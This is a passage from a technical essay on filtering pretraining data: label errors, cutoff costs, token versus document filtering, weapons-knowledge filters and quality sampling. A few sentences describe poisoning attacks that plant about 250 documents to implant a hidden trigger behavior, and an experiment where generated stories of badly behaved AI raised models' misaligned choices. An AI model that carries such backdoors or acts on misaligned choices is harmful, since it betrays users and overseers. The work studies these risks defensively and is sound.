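For the example corpus, the weights are 1.06 and −0.12. The negative weight trains the model to make the rejected documents less likely. This cancels the total contribution of the 2,000 missed documents if their content is similar to that of the 18,000 caught ones, but harmful documents that a scorer misses probably differ from those it catches. The model would also train against 49,000 harmless documents, although the higher weight on accepted documents makes up for this if the false alarms are random. Natarajan and colleagues prove their result for a bounded loss, but the loss on a document has no upper limit as its probability falls toward zero, so training could keep lowering the probability of rejected documents indefinitely.

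### Tagging: the label becomes an input

In conditional training, the model learns what kind of text tends to follow each tag. A wrong tag in front of a document doesn't change the document's words, so the error is in the input and the targets are still correct.

A small minority of wrong labels usually doesn't change a classifier's answer, because a classifier outputs only the most likely class. A language model samples from the whole distribution it has learned, so it can reproduce the errors too. If all accepted documents in the example corpus are tagged "good", 0.21% of the text after that tag is harmful, and a model that fits the data perfectly would generate harmful text after the tag at about that rate. Random wrong tags reduce the contrast between the two tags but don't reverse it, as long as harmful text is still more common after "bad" than after "good".

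Systematic errors again have a different effect. Suppose a scorer gives the "bad" tag to most text in one dialect. A filter would remove this text, whereas tagging lets the model learn from it. But the model also learns to associate the dialect with the "bad" tag, so it will tend to avoid the dialect when a developer asks for "good" text, though it should still read the dialect well. These are also predictions based on how conditional training works.

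Memorization could matter for tags on widely copied documents. If a scorer gives every copy of a page the same wrong tag, the model trains on that pairing many times and has more opportunity to memorize it.

### Wrong labels and noisy text

Some studies of "noisy data" in pretraining add meaningless text to the corpus, which is a different problem from wrong scores on meaningful text. They are relevant when a quality filter lets gibberish through.

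In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on web text mixed with 1%, 5% or 20% random tokens. The loss on clean text rose by only 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise.

They also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal representations for four text classification tasks. Average accuracy was 71.2% without noise and 71.3% with 20% noise. In a separate test, they drew the random tokens from a narrow, bell-shaped distribution over the vocabulary. Accuracy fell to 69.8% with a linear classifier but didn't fall with a small neural network. The model trained on this noise had a lower loss on clean text than one trained on evenly spread noise, so a small change in loss doesn't guarantee a small change in what the model can do.

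Their explanation is that random tokens look nothing like real text, so the model can learn to predict gibberish after gibberish without changing what it predicts after an English sentence. Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, suspect that this separate learning also does harm, because models come to rely on earlier random tokens when they predict later ones.

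Other kinds of noise can make training fail. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters and repeated each setup with 20 random seeds. They counted a run as diverged if its loss rose well above its earlier minimum and stayed there, which never happened in runs on clean text.

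Zhang, Garg and colleagues inserted random tokens into documents so that the noise made up 55% of the text. Training runs diverged more often when the noise came from a few tokens than when it came from the full vocabulary of 200,000, and most often when it came from just five. With five-token noise in a model of 540 million parameters, no run diverged at 30% noise and all of them did at 70%. Real noise can also come from a narrow range of tokens, as in the long strings of digits and letters that identify files.

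Deeper models were more likely to diverge. With only 5% noise, a model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15% of runs. Making models wider had little effect. According to the paper, Ru and colleagues used noise from the full vocabulary, which probably explains why they saw no divergence.

These failures are largely avoidable. The models lacked QK-layernorm, a common step that keeps the numbers inside the attention mechanism from growing too large, and adding it prevented every divergence, even at 70% noise. Among runs that didn't diverge, those with more noise still had a higher loss on clean text, so cleaning the data remained the better solution.

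A few missed harmful documents could still matter, despite the small losses in the GPT-2 experiment. Random tokens contain almost nothing to learn, but clear instructions for making a weapon contain a lot. If a model can keep different kinds of text apart, it can learn the instructions with little effect on its predictions for other text. A developer who monitors only the loss on ordinary text could therefore overlook the harm.

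### When cleaning helps

Whether cleaning is worthwhile also depends on the model's capacity. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) compares training on all the labels that several people give each example with training on only the majority vote. In the paper's theoretical analysis, a model that can represent how the labels arise, including the disagreements, learns more from the full set. If the model can't, the majority vote is more robust, although learning is slower. In the paper's experiments, training on all the labels also gave better-calibrated predictions.

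When two out of five raters call a text harmful, a flexible scorer can learn from the individual ratings that the case is uncertain, but a majority vote would record the text as harmless. Majority voting also doesn't remove systematic errors, since most raters may share them.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, cite this theory as consistent with their results on web text. They trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Most of the filtered versions gave better results for small models. For models with at least 330 million parameters, trained for enough passes over the data, the unfiltered sample gave the lowest loss on three collections of cleaner text. The largest models even benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order.

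The comparison with the labeling theory is loose, because a majority vote keeps every example and a filter discards some. Mohri and colleagues also project that training on all of Common Crawl would not beat one standard filter until about 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times the figure they cite for the largest current pretraining runs. They measured how well models predict good text, but a harm filter is meant to keep a model from learning harmful text, so a large model's ability to learn from nearly everything is a reason to filter.

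When they added twice as much shuffled text as the original sample, a 330-million-parameter model improved on average, but not on the first token of each document. A few words are enough to show whether a document is shuffled, but the model has no such evidence when it predicts the first token. A wrong tag probably has the most influence there too, before the text shows what kind of document it is.

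Mohri and colleagues expect false content to be more harmful than gibberish. A model that reads often enough that the capital of France is Copenhagen should learn exactly that. They didn't test this by training, but they offer a simple mathematical model. It treats the probability that a language model gives to an answer as the share of similar training texts that contain that answer, with more weight on the most similar texts. If p is that share for the correct answer, a filter changes it to:

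p × k(correct) / [p × k(correct) + (1 − p) × k(wrong)]

Here k(correct) and k(wrong) are the shares of correct and wrong texts that the filter keeps. Filtering helps only if, among texts similar to the question, it keeps a larger share of the correct ones than of the wrong ones.

Suppose 90% of the texts about a medical question are correct. A filter that keeps 90% of the correct texts and 50% of the wrong ones raises the correct share to 94%. But if the filter gives low scores to texts with clinical vocabulary, it might keep only 30% of the correct texts and 60% of the wrong ones, which are written in plainer language. The correct share then falls to 82%, even if the filter's average error rates over the whole corpus are low.

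## Missed harmful documents against harmless documents removed

Lowering the cutoff of a harm filter catches more harmful documents but also removes more harmless ones. To choose a cutoff, the developer must decide how many harmless documents are worth losing to keep one harmful document out of training.

### Turning two costs into a cutoff

Let C_M be the cost of a missed document and C_FA the cost of a false alarm. If a document has probability p of being harmful, accepting it has an expected cost of p × C_M, and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA. Rejecting it costs less when:

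p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

How likely a document must be to be harmful before a developer should remove it depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If the two errors are equally bad, the cutoff is 50%. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1/51, or about 2%, so the developer should remove even a document that is 97% likely to be harmless.

Suppose the scorer for the example corpus could run at three cutoffs:

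| Cutoff | Recall | False-alarm rate | Missed documents | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 50 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 5% | 2,000 | 49,000 | 149,000 |
| Middle | 95% | 8% | 1,000 | 78,400 | 128,400 |
| Low | 97% | 15% | 600 | 147,000 | 177,000 |

Moving from the high cutoff to the middle one catches 1,000 more harmful documents but removes 29,400 more harmless ones, or about 29 for each harmful document caught. This is worthwhile if missing one harmful document is as bad as removing 50 harmless ones. Under the same assumption, moving from the middle cutoff to the low one is not worthwhile, because it catches only 400 more harmful documents and removes another 68,600 harmless ones, or about 172 for each. Applying the rule leads to the same conclusions, since 3.3% of the documents between the high and middle cutoffs are harmful, which is above the 2%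 threshold, but only 0.6% of those between the middle and low cutoffs are.

People can easily say that one missed harmful document is as bad as 50 false alarms without believing it. At that ratio and with no scorer, training on the whole example corpus would be as bad as 1,000,000 false alarms (20,000 × 50), while discarding it would produce only 980,000. A developer who finds it absurd to prefer discarding everything can choose a lower ratio or drop the assumption that every false alarm is equally bad. The assumption is weaker than the ratio, because losing a random 5% of the harmless text does little damage, but losing the last 5% leaves nothing to train on. The rule is therefore most reliable for small changes to a filter that already keeps most of the corpus.

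### Cutoffs on scores that are not probabilities

The rule also requires scores calibrated for the corpus being filtered. The scorer described earlier is calibrated for a half-harmful sample, so it gives a score of about 0.5 to a document in the example corpus with a 2% chance of harm. The right cutoff on its scale is therefore about 0.5. A developer who applied the 2% cutoff to the raw scores would reject documents with a chance of harm as low as 0.04%, as if a miss were 2,450 times as bad as a false alarm.

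Published cutoffs look strange when read as probabilities. O'Brien and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.0105 in their filter for hazardous biology, which would mean that a miss is about 94 times as bad as a false alarm. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that Anthropic built for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with a cutoff of 0.939. That would mean a false alarm is about 15 times as bad as a miss, which is hard to reconcile with the filter's purpose.

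O'Brien and colleagues report the share of documents that their cutoff removed, and Chen and colleagues trained and compared models at several cutoffs. Neither team derived its cutoff by weighing the harm of missing a harmful document against the loss from removing a harmless one. The two cutoffs come from different classifiers with different training data, so they aren't comparable, and neither can be copied to a new scorer.

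Even the implied cost ratio of 94 depends on the share of unwanted documents among those that reach the classifier. That share was about 34% in the classifier's training sample. If it is only 10% among the documents that reach the classifier from the blocklist, the ratio rises to about 440.

The precise cutoff may matter less than these ratios suggest. O'Brien and colleagues also built a looser filter with a cutoff of 0.5, which removed 2.02% of the documents in the final stage of pretraining, compared with 4.96% at 0.0105. Lowering the cutoff nearly fiftyfold therefore removed only about another 3% of the documents, presumably because the classifier gives most texts a score very close to 0 or 1.

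### Flipping labels in a medical filter

Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted a filter's labels and trained models on the resulting data. Their models were too small to have dangerous skills worth measuring, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of related subjects such as biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on a collection of educational web pages, and gave larger models proportionally more text.

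They measured the effect as a compute slowdown, which is the filtered model's computation divided by the computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical articles. If the unfiltered model would need only a hundredth as much, the slowdown is 100. A large slowdown on medical text is good here because it means the filtered model learned little medicine for its size.

Their best classifier labels individual tokens as medical or not. It agreed with the reference labels on 89% of tokens. To simulate a worse classifier, they flipped each of its labels with probability r. A label is right after this step if it was right and stayed the same, or if it was wrong and flipped. With a = 0.89, the error rate is therefore:

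error rate = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a) = 0.11 + 0.78r

The experiment thus starts at an error rate of 11%. Flipping a tenth of the labels raises it to about 19%, and flipping half of them raises it to 50%, at which point the labels contain no information.

The slowdown followed a power law in the error rate. A small increase in errors made the filter much less effective when few labels were wrong, but had little effect when many already were.

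This is probably because the model responds to proportional changes in the amount of medical text it is trained on. Suppose the slowdown is proportional to m^(−g), where m is the number of missed documents and g is a positive constant. Halving m then always multiplies the slowdown by 2^g. A developer has to catch 10,000 more documents to halve m from 20,000, but only 100 more to halve it from 200.

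If harmful knowledge behaves this way, each missed document does more harm when fewer others get through, whereas the cutoff rule assumes that every miss does the same harm. A developer with a mediocre filter could raise recall a little, see almost no benefit and wrongly conclude that higher recall isn't worth losing more harmless documents.

The experiment gives only limited evidence of how much harm missed documents do. Rathi and Radford ran it only on models of up to 521 million parameters. They flipped labels in both directions, so some medical tokens returned to training while some harmless tokens dropped out. If a fifth of the tokens are medical, four out of five flips remove harmless text. The flips were also random, whereas a real scorer's errors cluster. The model can learn from complete sentences in a missed passage, but random flips leave it only scattered words, so the same error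 rate could have a different effect.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on misses alone in *Beyond Data Filtering*, which tests a method that masks gradients. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on short stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set, and varied only the share of Spanish text that escaped detection. Ordinary filtering quickly lost its effect when even a few Spanish stories got through. The setup is tiny, but the result follows the same pattern.

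Rathi and Radford also tried turning their filter on partway through training, which amounts to missing every medical token before that point. Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

### Accepting more false alarms to raise recall

A much lower cutoff would reduce these damaging misses. Rathi and Radford argue that it can make even a poor classifier an effective filter. An aggressive cutoff can remove nearly all the medical text and most of the harmless text, and a large enough model can then learn the wanted subjects from the harmless text that remains.

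If the developer has plenty of raw text, an extreme cutoff can let through far fewer harmful documents while keeping about as many harmless ones. Suppose such a cutoff gives a recall of 99.9% and a false-alarm rate of 60% on the example corpus. The filter then accepts 392,000 harmless documents and 20 harmful ones. If the developer applies it to a raw corpus 2.4 times as large, it accepts about as many harmless documents as the original filter did, but only 48 harmful ones instead of 2,000. However, the accepted documents will include little on subjects close to the harmful ones, and a larger raw corpus doesn't fix that.

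Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 521 million parameters on data filtered at a range of cutoffs. As the models grew, more aggressive filters came closer to the goal of high loss on medical text and low loss on other text, but they also made the models worse in general.

The test supports lower cutoffs, but it doesn't show that a bad classifier is good enough, because it varied the cutoff of the best classifier. A classifier that ranks documents poorly has to reject many more harmless ones to reach the same recall. A separate comparison used classifiers of different quality, each set to remove exactly 20% of tokens, and the better classifiers generally made better filters. This comparison is probably closer to the choice that most developers face, since they can't discard unlimited amounts of text.

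### Removing tokens instead of documents

Developers can also reduce the tradeoff between misses and false alarms by scoring smaller pieces of text. A document filter must keep or drop a whole page even if only one paragraph is harmful. Rathi and Radford compared document filtering with two ways of filtering individual medical tokens. Loss masking lets the model read these tokens as context but doesn't train it to predict them. Removal also replaces each one with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

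For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, token filtering caused a compute slowdown of over 7,000 times on medical text, compared with about 30 times for document filtering. In another test, between 3% and 50% of all tokens were removed from the training data of 521-million-parameter models. At the same loss on medical text, models trained with token filtering consistently had a lower loss on biology than those trained with document filtering.

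The document classifier scored higher than the token classifier on web pages, with an F1 of 0.94 against 0.89, but its labels were less useful for filtering. It labeled 18% of documents medical, and only half of the tokens in those documents were medical, so even a perfectly executed document filter removed as much harmless text as medical text. It also left in the medical sentences scattered through other pages, since only about 23% of documents had no medical tokens.

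The 7,000-fold slowdown needs some caution because it presumably relies on extending the unfiltered models' curve below the smallest of them. If training text grows in proportion to model size, computation grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, so the range from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters covers a factor of only about 900 in computation.

The gap also looks smaller on ordinary tests. On two sets of medical exam questions, models with either kind of filter scored near chance, though the token-filtered models did worse on one set. The difference was clearer in written answers. When asked how adults get botulism, the document-filtered model gave a muddled account of food poisoning, while the model with loss masking attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

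None of the filters noticeably lowered scores on science and humanities questions outside biology, but token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology itself. False alarms therefore seem to lower scores mainly on subjects close to the one the developer wants to remove, and an average over all subjects would hide the drop.

### Filters for weapons-related knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues worked at a larger scale and closer to the real danger. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, of which the last 50 billion formed a final stage with more scientific and instructional text. They compared two main filters:

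- The strong filter drops every document with at least two blocklisted terms. It removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the final stage.
- The weak filter does the same in the main stage. In the final stage, it sends the flagged documents to the classifier and drops only those above the cutoff, which came to 4.96%.

They also trained one model with the classifier in both stages and another with it only in the main stage. They then tested the models' knowledge of hazardous biology in two ways. The multiple-choice test shows the model four answers and leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the completion test, the model doesn't see the options together, and the option it gives the highest probability counts as its answer. Random guessing would score 25% on both tests.

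| Main stage | Final stage | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, completion | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist (strong filter) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier (weak filter) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
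| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

All four filters brought the completion score to about chance and cut the multiple-choice score's margin above chance by roughly a third to a half. Removing the documents that the classifier would have cleared in the final stage had no consistent benefit, since it lowered one hazard score by about two points and raised the other by about one. Those documents were probably mostly false alarms, as the classifier's developers intended.

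The general scores do not prove that a gentler filter gives a better model. The weak filter's model beat the unfiltered one by almost two points on average, mainly because of a seven-point lead on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Removing biology seems unlikely to help with that. The unfiltered model's LAMBADA score also rose by nearly ten points when the researchers briefly trained it on multiple-choice questions, so the test seems very sensitive to details of training. The differences between filters are small enough that I would not rank them based on one model each.

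The general scores suggest that removing harmless documents does little harm to general performance in this setting. The main stage used about 410 million documents. If one in a thousand was hazardous and the blocklist kept its 98% recall, it caught about 400,000 hazardous documents and missed about 8,000. It also rejected about 85 harmless documents for each hazardous one. Yet with the strong filter, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional subjects, fell only from 44.9% to 43.2%. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one because O'Brien and colleagues repeated some of the remaining text. A developer who trained on less text instead might lose more accuracy.

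The missed documents also left the filtered models with little hidden knowledge that an attacker could recover. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous papers, over ten times as much training as models with safeguards added after pretraining could resist. But when a prompt contained the hazardous information, the filtered models could use it much as the unfiltered model did.

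Anthropic's filter had a smaller effect. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, with and without the filter, on equal numbers of documents. At the cutoff of 0.939, the filter lowered accuracy on questions about weapons-related knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with an error of 0.4 points. They describe this as a 33% reduction, measured against the unfiltered model's margin of 8.7 points above chance. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly.

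They repeated the comparison at other cutoffs to measure how much useful knowledge was lost with each reduction in hazardous knowledge. Overly aggressive filtering mainly reduced knowledge of chemistry and biology. Math scores rose at some cutoffs and fell at others, which looks like noise.

Chen and colleagues also found that a more accurate classifier can make a worse filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a definition of harmful content, had an F1 score of 0.96 on their test documents, compared with 0.94 for the small classifier they used on the corpus. When they added the prompted model as a second step, filtering no longer reduced weapons-related knowledge, which rose slightly instead. They suspect that the test scores were misleading because language models had written the test documents as answers to exam questions, and real web pages look different. If the second step could only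 clear documents that the first had flagged, it could let more harmful documents through but could not catch any that the first had missed.

### Missed documents in larger models

A scorer with fixed recall misses more documents as the corpus grows. On a corpus 100 times the size of the example corpus, 90% recall leaves 200,000 harmful documents instead of 2,000. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example. Both are reasons to expect missed documents to do more harm as corpora and models grow.

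Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, which seems to contradict this. But they compared each filtered model with an unfiltered model trained with the same computation. Suppose the loss on medical text falls with computation C as C^(−α) without a filter and as C^(−β) with one, where β is smaller than α. The filtered model then matches an unfiltered model trained with computation proportional to C^(β/α), so the slowdown grows as C^(1 − β/α).

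If β is half of α, a developer who uses 100 times more computation gets a slowdown 10 times larger, so the filter removes a larger share of what the model would have learned. But the filtered model's medical knowledge still grows as much as an unfiltered model's would with 10 times more computation. For a developer worried about whether a model can help build a weapon, the absolute level of knowledge matters more than the share removed.

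Results on deliberate attacks give another reason for concern. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that about 250 planted documents could implant a hidden behavior in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest.

Planted documents are more efficient than accidental misses because they all train the model on the same simple association between a trigger phrase and a response, and ordinary text offers almost no competing examples of what follows that phrase. The 2,000 missed documents in the example corpus cover many subjects and facts, and few of them reinforce each other. An attacker can also choose how many documents to plant and write them to pass the filter.

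Accidental misses could be more worrying than deliberate attacks in one respect. A model learns more easily from a dangerous document if it already understands the surrounding science, and larger models learn more of that science from harmless text. The attack experiments don't test this, because they use meaningless triggers with no related science to learn.

So the results don't contradict each other, but neither tests the question directly. A direct test would have to keep the number of missed documents fixed, increase the model size and the amount of clean text, and measure the forbidden knowledge itself. Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering may become more effective with scale up to a point, then less effective once models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, so their results can't rule this out.

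Until someone runs that experiment, it seems sensible to lower the cutoff as models grow, if harmless text is plentiful. When text is scarce, removing harmless documents also does more harm as models grow, since Mohri and colleagues found that larger models benefit from text that smaller models are better off without.

### Toxicity and behavior toward users

Missing a harmful document is arguably worse than removing a harmless one when the document contains dangerous knowledge, because a model that was never trained on instructions for culturing a virus has trouble explaining how to do it. It is less clear that removing insults from the training data makes a model polite.

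*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre et al., 2023) and *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li et al., 2025) suggest the opposite for toxic text. According to Rathi and Radford's summary of the two studies, models that see proportionally less toxic text in pretraining become worse at recognizing it and harder to train to refuse correctly. Similarly, Maini and colleagues found that a model trained only on the safest text later complied with more attacks.

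O'Brien and colleagues further tested Maini and colleagues' models. The filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones, and prompts containing several examples of bad behavior could still make them misbehave. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filter can remove precise facts because they come from a small set of documents, whereas a general tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on any particular knowledge.

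Rathi and Radford suggest that a model without medical training can learn to refuse medical questions because their vocabulary is unfamiliar. Toxic text mostly uses ordinary words, so a model has to understand how they are used to recognize it. In their refusal experiment, the model with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model but did not refuse ordinary requests notably more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. So even when a filter targets knowledge rather than toxicity, how it handles harmless text can affect later safety training.

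Tice and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of bad text left in with good text left out. Besides removing text about AI systems, they generated documents in which an AI behaves well or badly in a difficult situation, and added one kind or the other to unfiltered data as about 1% of the tokens. They tested the models on questions closely related to these documents, and on questions from textbooks for which they had generated no documents:

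| Training data | Misaligned choices, related questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

On the related questions, the good examples moved the result by 36 points and the bad examples by 6. If individual documents had effects in the same proportion, wrongly removing a good example would do six times as much harm as missing a bad one, and the cutoff would be 6/7, or about 86%. This is only a rough illustration, because the researchers generated the documents for this purpose and most false alarms on the web would be neutral text rather than examples of good behavior. Still, reusing a 2% cutoff from a weapons filter would be a mistake.

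Missing some harmful documents could even be beneficial. After the same safety training, the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI chose misaligned actions less often than the unfiltered model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away, although they also found that some ways of adding such text caused a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

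None of these studies varied label error. The toxicity studies compared different amounts of toxic text, and Tice and colleagues compared different kinds of text about AI. A developer can infer that a few random misses by a toxicity filter probably do little harm. Systematic false alarms are a greater worry, especially if the filter rejects the pages a model would need in order to learn why an insult is offensive or how to respond to it.

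## Choosing between a hard cutoff, random sampling and score buckets

The cost rule for harm filters leads to a hard cutoff. For quality scores, developers often use softer rules, such as random sampling or score buckets with different repetition rates.

### What happens near a cutoff

Suppose a developer keeps documents with a quality score of at least 0.50. Two copies of a recipe, one with a longer cookie notice, might score 0.51 and 0.49, so the model trains on only one of them. How often this happens depends on how many documents have scores near the cutoff. If f is the share of documents per unit of score at the cutoff, shifting every score by a small amount δ moves about f × δ of the documents across it.

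Scores can be much denser in some ranges than in others. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) gives calibrated quality scores for single lines of web text, with 75% of lines above 0.90 and 17% between 0.50 and 0.90. On average, a shift of 0.01 would move about 0.4% of lines across a cutoff between 0.50 and 0.90, but about 7.5% across a cutoff above 0.90.

Other scorers give most documents a very low score. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, trained a classifier on Nordic languages and ran it on French web text. The 90th percentile of its scores was 0.027, so a developer who wanted the top tenth of documents would need to set the cutoff there. Adding 0.01 to every score could then admit a large amount of text that the cutoff would otherwise reject.

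FineWeb-Edu, a widely used educational subset of the web, has a similar problem on a coarser scale. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), the developers rounded each document's raw score to a whole number from 0 to 5 and kept documents with a 3 or higher. A document with a raw score of 2.51 is therefore kept, while one with 2.49 is dropped. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that FineWeb-Edu holds 1.3 trillion tokens at this cutoff and 5.4 trillion at a cutoff of 2. If the 4.1 trillion tokens with a rounded score of 2 were spread evenly across raw scores from 1.5 to 2.5, raising every raw score by 0.1 would add about 0.4 trillion tokens, or nearly a third of the dataset. The real figure is probably lower, because text becomes scarcer as the score rises.

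A developer can avoid some of this by fixing the share of documents to keep instead of the score. A shift that affects all documents equally then changes nothing, because the ranking stays the same. But if the scorer gives one dialect or topic slightly lower scores than it should, that group still loses many documents when many scores fall near the cutoff. Ties can also make an exact share impossible. *AboutMe* (2024), a study of pretraining filters, aimed to remove the bottom 10% of pages by each filter's score, but two language detectors gave so many pages the same score that it had to remove 5.2% and 8.7% instead.

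### Why strict selection favors the scorer's mistakes

A document can get a high score because it is good or because the scorer overrates it. To see how much each matters, suppose quality and score both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.7. We can then write:

score = 0.7 × quality + 0.71 × error

Here the error is independent of quality and also has a standard deviation of 1. If a developer keeps a share k of the documents, and the cutoff is t standard deviations above the mean, the average quality of the kept documents is:

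0.7 × φ(t) / k

where φ(t) is the height of the normal curve at t. For the top 10%, t is 1.28 and φ(t) is 0.1755, so the average quality is 1.23 standard deviations above the mean. A perfect scorer would reach 1.75.

| Share kept | Average quality, perfect scorer | Average quality, correlation of 0.7 | Average error, correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
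| 1% | 2.67 | 1.87 | 1.90 |

The filter selects for errors slightly more strongly than for quality, and the average error and average quality of the documents it keeps both rise as the cutoff gets stricter. The filter also rejects more than half of the documents that are truly in the top 10%.

In this model, tightening the cutoff still always raises average quality. Real scorers can do worse, because their largest errors may be concentrated among the highest-scoring documents. Suppose a corpus of a million documents contains 5,000 spam pages with enough textbook phrases to get the highest scores. Spam then makes up 5% of the kept documents if the developer keeps the top 10%, and half of them if the developer keeps only the top 1%.

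Two reasonable scorers can also disagree widely about which documents are best. In their paper on NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CC* dataset, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) compared FineWeb-Edu's scorer with the one used for DCLM, another filtered dataset. The two scorers agreed on only 10% of the documents that at least one of them rated high quality. Some of this disagreement is intended, since FineWeb-Edu's scorer rates educational value and DCLM's was trained on instructions and popular explanations from Reddit. A strict cutoff on either score would still reject most of what the other scorer rates highest.

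### GPT-3's random rule

OpenAI used a random rule to filter training documents for its language model GPT-3, so that some low-scoring documents would be kept. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how the developers scored documents with a classifier trained to tell curated text from raw Common Crawl text. For each document, they then drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which produces mostly small numbers and a few large ones, and kept the document if the number was greater than 1 − score.

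In the version they used, the random number exceeds x with probability (1 + x)^(−α), where a larger α makes large numbers rarer. Substituting 1 − score for x gives the probability of keeping a document:

(2 − score)^(−α)

GPT-3's developers set α to 9, which made the scores of the kept documents resemble those of WebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit. *The Pile* (2021) used 3 because that gave the dataset size its developers wanted.

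| Score | Chance of keeping the document, α = 9 | Chance of keeping the document, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Two near-identical documents now have nearly the same chance of being kept. The rule also reduces the damage when a scorer consistently underrates good pages. Suppose a scorer wrongly gives 0.5 to all 1,000 good pages on amateur radio. A cutoff of 0.6 would remove the whole subject, but GPT-3's rule would keep about 26 pages, which might be enough for a model to learn the basics. It would also keep about 2,600 of every 100,000 spam pages with the same score.

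If every error of a given kind does the same harm, random sampling can't improve on the rule that keeps or drops each document according to which choice has the lower expected harm, because a random draw sometimes makes the other choice. Random sampling helps when a document's value depends on what else is in the corpus. For example, a model may learn more from the first few pages on amateur radio than from the thousandth page on celebrity news.

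### Sampling with a temperature

A developer can also make the amount of randomness adjustable. Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of texts on four attributes, such as educational value, and trained a scorer to predict the results. They then sampled documents without replacement, giving each document a probability proportional to:

exp(score / τ)

The temperature τ controls how much the score matters. The rule approaches a hard cutoff that keeps the top documents as τ approaches 0, and uniform sampling, which ignores the score, as τ grows. Wettig and colleagues rescaled the scores to a standard deviation of 1, so at τ = 2 a one-standard-deviation increase in score multiplies a document's sampling weight by e^0.5, or about 1.65.

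Here is how a hard cutoff and sampling at τ = 2 treat documents if both keep 10% of a corpus with normally distributed scores:

| Document's rank by score | Chance with a hard cutoff | Chance with sampling at τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile | 0% | 3% |
| 50th percentile | 0% | 9% |
| 89th percentile | 0% | 16% |
| 91st percentile | 100% | 17% |
| 99th percentile | 100% | 26% |

Random sampling removes the jump at the cutoff, but it also loses most of the gain in quality. In the model with a correlation of 0.7, the sampled documents average only about 0.33 standard deviations above the mean in quality, compared with 1.23 for documents selected by the cutoff.

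Score-based sampling worked well in practice, although it seems like a poor trade. Wettig and colleagues used several methods to select 30 billion tokens from 260 billion, and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on each selection. For educational value, the hard cutoff and sampling at τ = 2 both averaged 46.7% accuracy across ten tests, compared with 44.9% for uniform sampling. Score-based sampling beat uniform sampling on all ten tests, while the hard cutoff did worse on some, including questions about world knowledge. For the other three attributes, score-based sampling gave a higher average than the cutoff.

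The difference in perplexity was larger. On held-out text from the original corpus, perplexity was 8.96 with uniform selection, 8.91 with sampling for educational value and 10.59 with the hard cutoff. This test favors broad selections because it includes the kinds of text that a strict filter removes, but the result is still good evidence that the top-scoring documents leave out much of what the corpus contains.

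This is probably partly because sampling dilutes the scorer's systematic errors. Wettig and colleagues found that some of the documents their scorer rated highest for educational value were about schools and universities but didn't teach anything. A hard cutoff keeps all such pages, whereas sampling keeps only some. The researchers also used the scores to select a tenth of a set of web pages with known topics. Sampling for educational value kept 16% of the pages about research and universities and 6% of those about women's fashion. The imbalance was much greater with a hard cutoff.

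### Why random sampling is risky for harmful text

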